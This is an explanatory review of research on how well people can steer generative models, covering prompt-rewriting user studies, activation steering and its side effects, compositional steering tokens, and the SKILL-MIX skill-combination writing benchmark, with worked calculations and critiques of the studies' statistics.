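The researchers made 118 goal headlines by asking a model to rewrite real news headlines, each in a particular style and tone. The 62 participants saw the original and the goal, and had five attempts to get the same model to rewrite the original to match the goal. Another 70 people rated the results.

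| Model | Average satisfaction (1 to 4) | Raters very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |
| Overall | 2.54 | 18% | 47% |

The paper's text reports that 17 percent of all ratings were "very satisfied", one point lower than in its table. The results look better by the average rating of 2.54, which is almost exactly the middle of the scale and suggests that the typical headline was a partial match. The evidence that refinement doesn't help is stronger here than in the image study. Last attempts beat first attempts 47 percent of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, so there was no detectable improvement over five attempts.

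One participant's attempts, which the paper prints in full, show how this can happen. The original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article. The model's first headline ended with "Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which was already close to the goal.

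But the participant could not use the word "Sopranos", and next asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently as a hint. The model took the hint literally and wrote "High Notes of Heredity". The prompt kept all the earlier instructions, so it eventually included requests for both a scientific tone and a less scientific one. The fifth headline contained the name Michael Gandolfini but no longer included the critical analysis or the artistic evolution.

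In ordinary use, this person would have typed "mention *The Sopranos*" and probably succeeded. The ban makes the task partly a test of conveying something without naming it, so the study probably overstates how hard it is to steer a language model toward a known text. It is more relevant when people recognize a style but lack the words for it.

### A property of the person and the model together

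The output h in the formula depends on the user as well as the model, and Vafa and colleagues note that two people with the same goal may steer differently. Professional illustrators might have a smaller steerability gap than the study's online participants with the same model.

*As generative models improve people adapt their prompts* reports that people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer than people using DALL-E 2, although they did not know which model they had. It attributes about half of the newer model's advantage to the model itself and about half to the changed prompts. A test that gave the new model only old prompts would have missed the gain from the changed prompts.

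It is risky to apply the headline results to current systems because all five language models date from 2024, and both the models and people's habits have changed since then. No repeat of the study with 2026 models appears to have been published. Better instruction following might have narrowed the gap considerably, but it would not necessarily help a person who cannot describe the goal.

### Counting prompts in an online game

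A tester can also measure how many attempts people need to get close enough to a target, rather than how close they get in five attempts. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) took this approach with an online game. Players made 51,026 attempts to copy 191 target images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. After each prompt, the game showed the new image and a similarity score from 0 to 100.

The researchers divided the scores into five bands and counted how often a prompt moved players from one band to another. They used these frequencies to simulate how many prompts a player would need to reach the top band, which starts at 81. The expected number of prompts is their measure of steerability, and lower is better.

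A version with three bands shows the calculation. Suppose a player in the low band has a 60 percent chance of staying there after the next prompt and a 40 percent chance of moving to the middle. From the middle, the chances are 20 percent for falling back, 60 percent for staying and 20 percent for reaching the top. If L and M are the expected numbers of further prompts from the low and middle bands, then:

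L = 1 + 0.6L + 0.4M

M = 1 + 0.2L + 0.6M

The solution is L = 10 and M = 7.5. The method assumes that only the current band matters, so it ignores what players have learned and treats a player on a ninth prompt like one on a second prompt with the same score.

By this measure, people could steer the model more easily toward images of cities and nature than toward artistic and fantasy images. But the targets included 77 real images, which the model may have been unable to reproduce, so needing many prompts could mean either that the model was hard to steer or that it could not make the picture. The score is also only a rough guide to similarity, as its correlation with people's own ratings was 0.58.

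Individual edits were unreliable here too. A new prompt raised the score 48.6 percent of the time, left it about the same 10.2 percent of the time, and lowered it the remaining 41 percent. Even so, the average score rose from 51.9 on players' first prompts to 70.3 on their last. Players had several advantages over participants in the later study. They saw a score after each attempt, could continue as long as they liked, and worked with a fixed seed that the researchers had chosen to suit the target.

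Players who did well used different wording from one another. Vodrahalli and Zou found that the final prompts for an image were almost as varied as the first ones, although each player tended to make small changes to the same basic description. Many prompts can therefore lead to a good copy, and a person who starts with a poor prompt may do better to start over than to keep editing it.

### Choosing a picture instead of describing it

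If people struggle to describe a picture in words, an interface can ask them to write less. Vafa and colleagues tested one in which the user writes a single prompt. Then, in each of four rounds, the model offers two variations on the current picture, and the user picks one or keeps the current one.

The variations come from mixing the noise behind the current picture, z, with fresh noise, e:

new noise = [(1 − s)z + se] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

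The number s sets the size of the change. At s = 0.1, the weights on the old and fresh noise are 0.99 and 0.11, so the new picture resembles the current one. At s = 1, only the fresh noise remains. The denominator keeps the overall amount of noise constant.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a good value of s for each round. They ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always chose the suggestion closest to a goal image. Training rewarded the values that brought the final image nearest to the goal. With real users, the system applied those values without access to the goal.

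They then compared the methods in a study of 500 people, using an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some goals came from the same varied captions as before, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are especially hard to describe. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim score from the first image to the last, and how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

| Method | Varied images: gain | Varied images: closer | Tile patterns: gain | Tile patterns: closer |
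|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing among trained variations produced more than twice the gain of rewriting, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the 0.025 figure for varied images has a standard error of 0.010. Choice may also have contributed more to the gain than reinforcement learning did. On the varied images, the average gain was 0.013 higher with trained variations than with random ones, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Vafa and colleagues attributed the doubling to reinforcement learning in their March 2025 abstract, but to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" in the abstract they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

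The comparison also favours choosing between suggestions because the researchers scored the last picture. A user who disliked both suggestions could keep the current picture, whereas a new text prompt could replace a good picture with a worse one. A text interface that let people return to their best result might reduce the difference.

Every method used the same model, and mixing noise only leads to pictures the model could already make, so the gains came from a smaller steerability gap rather than a larger producible set. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, sets the broader aim of making everything in the producible set easy for people to reach.

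### Sliders for a writer's draft

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, October 2026) applies a similar idea to text, giving writers sliders for qualities such as formality or urgency. Earlier tools built sliders from preferences the user had already stated, while DimSteer looks for ways the model's own answers to a prompt tend to vary.

Qwen3.5-4B writes 30 versions for each prompt. A program records the model's internal activity for each version and finds up to three directions along which the versions differ most. A second language model reads examples from both ends of each direction and names the direction. When the writer moves a slider, the program uses activation steering to push Qwen3.5-4B in that direction while the model rewrites the draft.

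Sixteen people who regularly used AI for writing revised five drafts with the sliders and five with an ordinary chat interface that used the same model. The median effort rating on a seven-point scale was 2 with the sliders and 6 with chat, and the average time per draft was 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with chat. People rated their own success at 6 with either interface.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 indicated that they would not have thought of those requests themselves when writing a prompt. One participant wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not think of how to describe that quality, and liked a slider called "Dissonance".

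Less effort did not make people feel more in control. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with chat, and they split evenly over which they would use for their own writing. Participants in the slider condition were told to rely on the sliders, and several wanted to combine them with written requests. The sliders may also have had side effects, since people gave a median rating of 4.5, barely above neutral, when asked whether a slider changed only what its label described.

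Mallavarapu and Gu did not measure a steerability gap. Their participants had no text to copy, and no independent raters judged the drafts, so similar ratings for success could hide differences in quality. It is also unclear how much the method of finding the sliders matters. In a follow-up, eight other people compared the discovered labels with labels that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested. They preferred the discovered set in 21 of 32 comparisons, a lead that could easily be due to chance. They also saw only the labels and did not use the sliders.

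Giving DimSteer's users a goal text would make the gap measurable, but it would remove much of what they valued. The formula measures distance from a goal fixed at the start. A writer who discovers "Dissonance" on a slider may change the goal, and the formula would then count a welcome discovery as an error.

Sliders of this kind may also let a model produce outputs that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions meant to reflect practical use, that activation steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can reproduce. A different internal state need not lead to different text, but if it does, the slider has changed the producible set. A better result could then come from that change or from people reaching existing outputs more easily.

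## Interventions inside the model: steering one trait or several

Activation steering, the method behind DimSteer's sliders, needs access to a model's internal activity, so researchers mostly use it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can use it to strengthen a trait gradually, which is hard to do with a written prompt, and to test whether several controls work at once.

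### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Activation steering depends on the hypothesis that many traits correspond to directions in this space.

The usual way to find a direction is called difference of means. For enthusiasm, a researcher runs the model on some enthusiastic texts and some flat ones, averages the activity at one layer over each group, and subtracts the flat average from the enthusiastic one. Suppose the space had only two dimensions and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 0). The direction v would be (2, 1). While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of v to its activity h:

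new h = h + αv

If h is (0, 2) and the multiplier α is 0.5, the new activity is (1, 2.5). A negative multiplier pushes the model toward flat writing. The model's parameters stay the same, so setting α to zero restores its original behaviour.

### Why a stronger push damages the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what the multiplier α does in a simplified model where every word belongs to exactly one concept. In that model, steering multiplies each next word's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the results to add up to one. M measures how strongly the word goes with the trait, calculated as the word's average log-probability after texts that have the trait minus its average after texts that lack it.

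Suppose a restaurant review begins "The soup was", and the model's options for the next word are "lukewarm" (M = −1), "good" (M = 1) and "wonderful" (M = 2).

| Multiplier | lukewarm | good | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| 3 | 0% | 26% | 74% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

At a multiplier of 1, both positive words, "good" and "wonderful", have become more likely. Beyond that, "good" becomes less likely while "wonderful" keeps gaining, and at 6 the model almost always picks "wonderful". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words become more likely and then less likely, as "good" does, while the words most typical of the trait keep gaining.

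The same push also applies where the sentence needs an ordinary word. Suppose the next word should be "the", which has M = 0 and a probability of 99.9 percent, and "wonderful" has the remaining 0.1 percent. A multiplier of 4 makes "wonderful" about three times as likely as "the", and the sentence stops making sense. The peaks come at different multipliers in different contexts, so a multiplier that works for one prompt may be too strong for another.

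Real models show a similar pattern. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with multipliers from 1 to 20. As the multiplier rose, the trait grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then weakened, presumably because garbled text expresses no trait clearly. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. *From Stories to Features* (2026) likewise reports that the target concept becomes more prominent as the multiplier rises, while fluency and relevance to the instruction decline.

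Steering also worked better for some kinds of behaviour than others. On a 100-point scale, it scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the same model's 87.9 with a prompt. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that a direction can change a model's manner but cannot supply the biographical knowledge a role requires. They also found that the distance between the two groups of examples did not predict success (the correlation was −0.045), so a researcher has to try a direction to find out whether it works.

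### What to express, how, and in which words

A request for enthusiasm leaves a model a lot of freedom, whereas a request for the word "hooray" leaves very little. SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tests both. It covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) at three levels of specification:

| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Language features |
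|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | Autonomy | High enthusiasm | More redundancy |
| 2: how to express it | Present decisions as self-made | Use celebratory emphasis | Paraphrase each point immediately |
| 3: in which exact form | Include "self-authored" | Include "hooray" | Include "(i.e.," |

Each domain has eight concepts per level, each with 70 training questions and 30 test questions. GPT-4.1 mini graded every answer from 0 to 4 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, grades of 4, 3 and 1 have an ordinary average of 2.67 but a harmonic mean of 1.89.

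The researchers compared prompting with three ways of finding a direction: difference of means; principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most; and RePS, which trains a direction on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They chose the multipliers using separate validation questions. The table shows overall scores, averaged here over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

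| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Principal component | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Activation steering gave less control as the target got more specific, but prompting did about as well at level 3 as at level 1, so the paper's conclusion that control weakens with specificity doesn't hold for prompting. The decline in activation steering was also less gradual than the paper suggests, since difference of means did as well at level 2 as at level 1 and then collapsed at level 3.

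One likely reason is that a prompt can contain the word "hooray", so the model only has to copy it. A fixed direction has to make the model produce a rare word once, at a suitable place, while steering it equally at every other word. Increasing the multiplier did not solve the problem, since the concept score often stayed low even after the text had deteriorated.

### Side effects and whether we can forecast them

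SteerEval grades only the requested concept and the general quality of the answer, so it would not reveal that a more enthusiastic model had also become less careful. The rewriting tests showed side effects of this kind in prompted models, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) mapped them for activation steering.

They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and showing initiative, and found directions that reliably changed 52 of them in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They applied each direction at five strengths, all within the range where the text remained sound. A separate model graded the answers to 96 prompts from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The changes in grade form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If steering toward initiative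 raises the grade for detailed explanation from 2.0 to 2.4 across the range of strengths, the entry for that pair is 0.4.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per direction. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed the grades by about 0.007 points. About 64 percent of the variation in the matrix lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse, so a direction that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it explain more.

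Steering trait A often affects trait B differently from how steering B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the trait pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. A common check measures the angle between two steering directions, on the assumption that similar directions have similar effects. This angle is the same in either order, so the check cannot predict opposite effects. The best version of it explained only 23 percent of the variation.

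Ong and colleagues forecast the effects of steering without using steered text. From the model's ordinary answers, they learned a map W that estimates how activity at the steered layer affects activity at a later layer. For each behaviour, they also learned a probe r that detects it in the later layer's activity. The forecast effect of direction v on a behaviour is the dot product of Wv and r. Suppose Wv is (1, −2), the probe for thoroughness is (3, 1) and the probe for conciseness is (−1, 1). The forecasts are 3 − 2 = 1 for thoroughness and −1 − 2 = −3 for conciseness, so this direction should make the model slightly more thorough and much less concise.

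For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at ranking a direction's side effects by size and sign. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes could not recognize reliably.

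The forecast is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. It requires at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model instead of 128,000 steered ones. The reliability of the grades is a larger concern. A second grading model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

### Weighing strength against damage

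A method with side effects may still be the best one available, so we need to compare methods on both counts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did this for 23 methods with a suite called SteerScope. Its 15 metrics cover seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Concept expression | How clearly the target appears, from 0 to 2 |
| Language quality | Fluency |
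| Task capabilities | Language understanding, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions |
| Safety and reliability | Responses to harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness |
| Cross-lingual retention | How much of the effect survives when the prompt is in another language |
| Sample efficiency | How much of the effect remains with fewer training examples |
| Sample sensitivity | How much the effect depends on which examples the researcher picks |

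Yang and colleagues compared activation methods with good prompts, which another language model wrote for each concept. On both models they tested, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, any activation method that made the model express the target more strongly than the prompt did also caused more damage elsewhere. This result depends on how the damage is added up, and they gave eleven measures equal weight.

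Prompting is not the best choice in every case, because it gives no direct control over the strength of its effect. A-PSR, a trained method, varies its steering strength from token to token. On the smaller model, it raised concept expression by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. Someone who needs the stronger effect may accept A-PSR's side effects, which its adjustable strength helps to control.

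The researchers also tested the smaller model with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of the overall gain it had shown in English, A-PSR kept 92 percent and difference of means kept 46 percent. The effect on the target trait usually carried over, but the rest of the answer strayed further from the instruction than in English under 11 of the 13 methods compared.

### One token per behaviour and a learned "and"

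A user may want an answer that is in German, in title case and three sentences long. The simplest way to combine activation controls is to add their directions, but Kang and colleagues found that this works less well with three controls than with two. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues instead trained a model's controls to work together. They released the study in January and presented it at the ACL conference in July.

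A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before its first layer. A steering token is a list that corresponds to no word and is trained to produce one behaviour. To train a token for Spanish, researchers ran two copies of the same model. One received a question with the instruction "Answer in Spanish", and the other received the same question with the new token instead of the instruction. Training adjusted only the token's numbers, until the second copy predicted nearly the same words as the first.

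They then froze these tokens and trained one more to act as "and". One copy of the model received two written instructions, and the other received the two matching behaviour tokens with the "and" token between them. Since only the "and" token could change, it had to learn something useful for many different pairs. An extra penalty kept it from resembling any of the behaviour tokens.

The study used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, capitalization and number of sentences. The researchers left four of them out when training "and": German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each of these four still had its own token. An "unseen" combination contains at least one of the four. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every behaviour in the combination. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the difference in accuracy,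 in percentage points, between the best and worst order of the same three behaviours.

| Method | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen | Spread by order, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 18.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% | 55.8 |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% | 40.7 |
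| Tokens with the learned "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 25.5 |
| Learned "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% | 15.2 |

The learned "and" reached 59.6 percent on unseen combinations of three behaviours (59.5 in the paper's table), compared with 47.1 percent for the ordinary word "and" and 33.2 percent for tokens placed side by side. It had been trained only on pairs, so combining three behaviours was also new. This is good evidence that it learned something general about combining behaviours.

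Scores must have fallen on the unseen combinations because those are harder, rather than because of a failure to generalize. Scores for written instructions, which involved no training on the seen combinations, fell even further, from 83.7 to 54.0 percent. German in title case is one example of a harder combination, because German has its own rules for capitalizing nouns.

With three behaviours, written instructions were less accurate than tokens on unseen combinations but less sensitive to order. With two behaviours, tokens were slightly less sensitive to order than instructions. Using instructions and tokens together gave the best accuracy and the smallest spread for three behaviours.

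Whether the tokens work better than instructions depends on the model. On unseen combinations of three, the tokens did better in four of the seven models tested, though by only 0.1 points in Llama3-3B, and worse in Llama3-8B, OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. Using both did better than instructions alone in all seven models, by as much as 12.7 points in Llama3-8B.

Radevski and colleagues also tried ordinary activation steering, which produced broken text and got only 0.1 percent of the unseen combinations of three right. This fits the method's collapse at SteerEval's third level, since a word count or a title-case rule also requires an exact form. The study did not test less exact qualities such as tone, for which adding directions might work better.

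### Combining two kinds of control

The controls in the token study all act at the same point. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for combining controls that act at different points. Its input controls change the prompt, its structural controls change the parameters, its state controls change the internal activity, and its output controls change how the program selects text.

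An accompanying experiment, IBM's *Composite Steering for Truthfulness*, combines two of these controls in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The state control, PASTA, increases the model's attention to an instruction to answer truthfully. The output control, DeAL, has the model generate several continuations, scores them and keeps the best. The test used 147 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, with five runs per setting. The table shows results for PASTA at a strength of 20 and DeAL with a 20-token lookahead.

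| Control | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 86.9% |
| PASTA | 27.3% | 89.7% |
| DeAL | 42.3% | 64.9% |
| Both | 49.5% | 65.6% |

Together, the two controls raised truthfulness by 21.6 points, more than the 13.9 points expected if their separate effects (−0.5 and +14.4) added up. A control that appears useless when tested alone may therefore be useful in combination. Miehling and colleagues hypothesize that the extra gain arises because PASTA gives DeAL better continuations to choose from.

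The size of the interaction varied with the settings. With DeAL looking 15 tokens ahead, the two effects added up to 19.9 points, and the actual gain from combining them was 21.2. That 1.3-point difference is small enough to be noise, since truthfulness was 3.1 points below the baseline in a run with PASTA at a strength of 1, which multiplies attention by one and should change nothing.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparison. DeAL scored each continuation by its similarity to the test's own lists of correct and incorrect answers, which a real user would not have. The grader, a model with 7 billion parameters, also made clear mistakes. The unsteered model correctly stated that the Declaration of Independence was adopted on 4 July 1776 and signed on 2 August, but the grader marked this untruthful. With both controls, the model gave only the date of signing, which the question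 asked for, and the grader marked this answer uninformative.

### What belongs to the model and what to the method

A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model cannot produce a behaviour. If SteerEval had tested only difference of means, its three models would have appeared unable to use a specified word, but they did so readily when prompted. A successful intervention is more informative because it shows that the model can produce the behaviour under some form of control, though a user might not get the same result by prompting. The steered models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

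How effective a method appears depends on the test. Difference of means averaged about 3 out of 4 for expressing the concept at SteerEval's first level in Gemma-2-9B, but in SteerScope it raised expression by only 0.31 on a two-point scale in Gemma-2-2B. Much of the gap could come from the difference in model size, SteerScope's 500 narrower concepts, or its use of one multiplier for all of them.

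A difference between models is better evidence about the models themselves when it holds across steering methods. On unseen combinations of three behaviours, Qwen3-4B scored 55.6 percent with instructions, 60.7 percent with tokens and 58.0 percent with both. Gemma3-4B, a model of similar size, scored 21.1, 18.8 and 26.7 percent. Qwen scored far higher in all three cases, so it is probably the more steerable of the two for these constraints, although it might not be for others.

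Developers can also build steerability into a model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, gave a model a separate control channel from the start of its training. Alongside each stretch of text, the channel listed features that the text did or did not have, and the model learned to use them to predict the next word. The text cannot alter the channel. An ordinary model has to infer such features from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of a Reddit post can pull it toward that style.

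Their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than Pythia-2.8B and about as easy to steer as Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text. Because these models differ in training as well as design, Castillo and colleagues also trained two 400-million-parameter models with the same recipe, one with the channel and one conventional. The model with the channel was easier to steer, which is direct evidence that a model's design affects how well people can steer it.

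## Writing tests: combining skills, concepts and constraints in one text

Radevski and colleagues combined two or three behaviours at a time with their steering tokens. A tester who uses only prompts can ask for many more, since each new requirement is another line of text. Some writing tests require several rhetorical skills in one short paragraph, and others set up to 160 rules for a single essay.

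### Drawing skills from a list

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it almost certainly appears in a model's training data. The tester picks k skills and one topic at random and asks the model for a short text on the topic that uses all k skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model gets a chance to improve its first answer.

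A text can earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and using at most k − 1 sentences. The sentence limit prevents a model from giving each skill its own sentence.

In one item, GPT-4 had to write at most two sentences about sewing that showed a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". It wrote that if needles were the keys to crafting melodies, "every perfect stitch would be a note in a harmonious symphony", then asked whether the reader had noticed that the early bird's song sounds like Mozart. The grader accepted the red herring but gave no credit for modus ponens, because the text has an "if" and a "then" but never asserts the first part or draws the conclusion. The grader also deducted half a point for drifting away from sewing. A correct use of modus ponens would be "If the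 cloth is silk, I need a fine needle; it is silk, so I need one".

The main score is the percentage of draws on which a model earns full marks. For each draw, the model writes three texts, and only the best one counts. A grading model marks each text three times, and the majority of the three marks decides each point. A stricter version of the score leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name. The table shows both versions with GPT-4 as the grader.

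| Model | Version | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | Strict | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Strict | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Original | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Strict | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

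Counting the best of three texts makes the models look more reliable than they were. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-4's 36 percent at k = 5 would mean a success rate of about 14 percent per attempt. The task is also hard for people. The researchers took more than seven minutes per item when they tried it with four skills.

### Whether the combinations were new

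Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 could do more than repeat its training text, or whether it was a "stochastic parrot", as critics have called language models. They count a model as more than a parrot if it correctly combines skills and a topic that never appeared together in its training data.

The argument starts from the number of possible combinations. With 100 skills and k = 5, there are 100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520 sets of skills, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion possible prompts. But RedPajama, the public dataset the researchers used as a stand-in for a model's training data, has up to 50 billion sentences, several for every prompt. To show that most combinations are new, the argument therefore also depends on how rare the skills are.

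To estimate this, the researchers had GPT-4 check random three-sentence passages for random skills and topics. After they removed the common skills, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44 percent of passages and that of a topic at no more than 0.22 percent. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that match a particular prompt is at most:

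0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

This comes to about 4.7 for k = 4, 0.07 for k = 5 and 0.001 for k = 6. Success with four skills is therefore no evidence of novelty, since the average combination could have appeared several times. With five skills, at most 7 percent of the combinations would have appeared. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent in the strict version, so even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, about 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes must be on new combinations.

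The result for five skills is fragile. The strict scores seem to come from the original 100 draws, minus those that included a common skill. That would leave about 39 draws at k = 5, so GPT-4's 12 percent would be only about five texts, with a standard error of about 5 points. The result also depends on the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The 7 percent is based on RedPajama's 1.2 trillion tokens. A corpus of 2 trillion would raise it to 11 percent, almost as high as GPT-4's score.

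Some skills also occur together naturally, but the formula assumes they are independent. The researchers checked this assumption only for pairs. Their list includes the statistical syllogism, which applies a general rule to a particular case, and the fallacy of accident, which they define as an error within a statistical syllogism. A passage that shows the fallacy will therefore nearly always show the syllogism too. For a set of five skills that includes both, the expected number of matching passages would be about 4.7, the same as for four independent skills.

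These objections weaken the six-skill result less. Even if the training data were ten times larger, it would contain only about 1 percent of the combinations, well below GPT-4's 8 percent. But 8 percent of the remaining draws is only two or three texts, so the conclusion depends on whether the grader marked them correctly.

### How far to trust the grader

Yu and colleagues also had LLaMA-2-70B grade the texts. It gave its own texts full marks on 90 percent of draws at k = 2, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 28 percent. LLaMA-2-70B graded most models leniently, especially those in its own family. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found GPT-4 more accurate, though it also seemed to favour its own family slightly.

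Five language researchers also graded five of GPT-4's texts. GPT-4's grade on each point differed from the human average by a mean of 0.257, and the human graders' standard deviation was 0.261. GPT-4 was therefore about as close to the human average as a typical human grader was, but the human graders disagreed a lot. They were also stricter about whether a text made sense, a point that the grading models gave to more than 90 percent of texts.

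Small grading errors matter here because only the best of three texts counts. If a grader wrongly gave full marks to 4 percent of texts, a model that never succeeded would score about 12 percent, the same as GPT-4's strict score for five skills. Majority voting removes random errors but not consistent ones, such as a tendency to overlook a missing syllogism.

Full marks are also weak evidence of good writing, since only one point depends on whether the text makes sense. The creativity tests that Noever and Noever proposed would assess quality more fully.

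### Learning to combine skills from examples

The large gap between GPT-4 and the smaller models leaves open whether a smaller model can learn to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two smaller models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on 13,957 GPT-4 texts that had earned full marks. Of these, 4,077 showed one skill, 6,277 two and 3,603 three.

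The researchers divided the skills by category. The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, from areas such as logic and common-sense physics, appeared only on their own, in the single-skill texts. This detail is in a footnote, while the paper's abstract describes the models as having seen only the first group during fine-tuning. The test therefore shows whether a model can combine skills it has practised separately, not whether it can use skills that are new to it.

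The table gives the percentage of draws with full marks on held-out skills and topics. As in the earlier study, each draw is scored on the best of three texts.

| Model and training | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, original | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on up to two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Trained on up to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
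| Mistral-7B, original | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained on single skills | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Trained on up to two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Trained on up to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

The single-skill rows are the most useful comparison because they show how much a model gains from learning each skill and the test format alone. For LLaMA-2-13B, single-skill training raised the success rate on one held-out skill from 46 to 87 percent but hardly changed the rate on sets of three. The improvement on those sets, from 5 to 37 percent, came from training on examples that combine skills. For Mistral-7B, better use of single skills explains more of the gain, but far from all of it.

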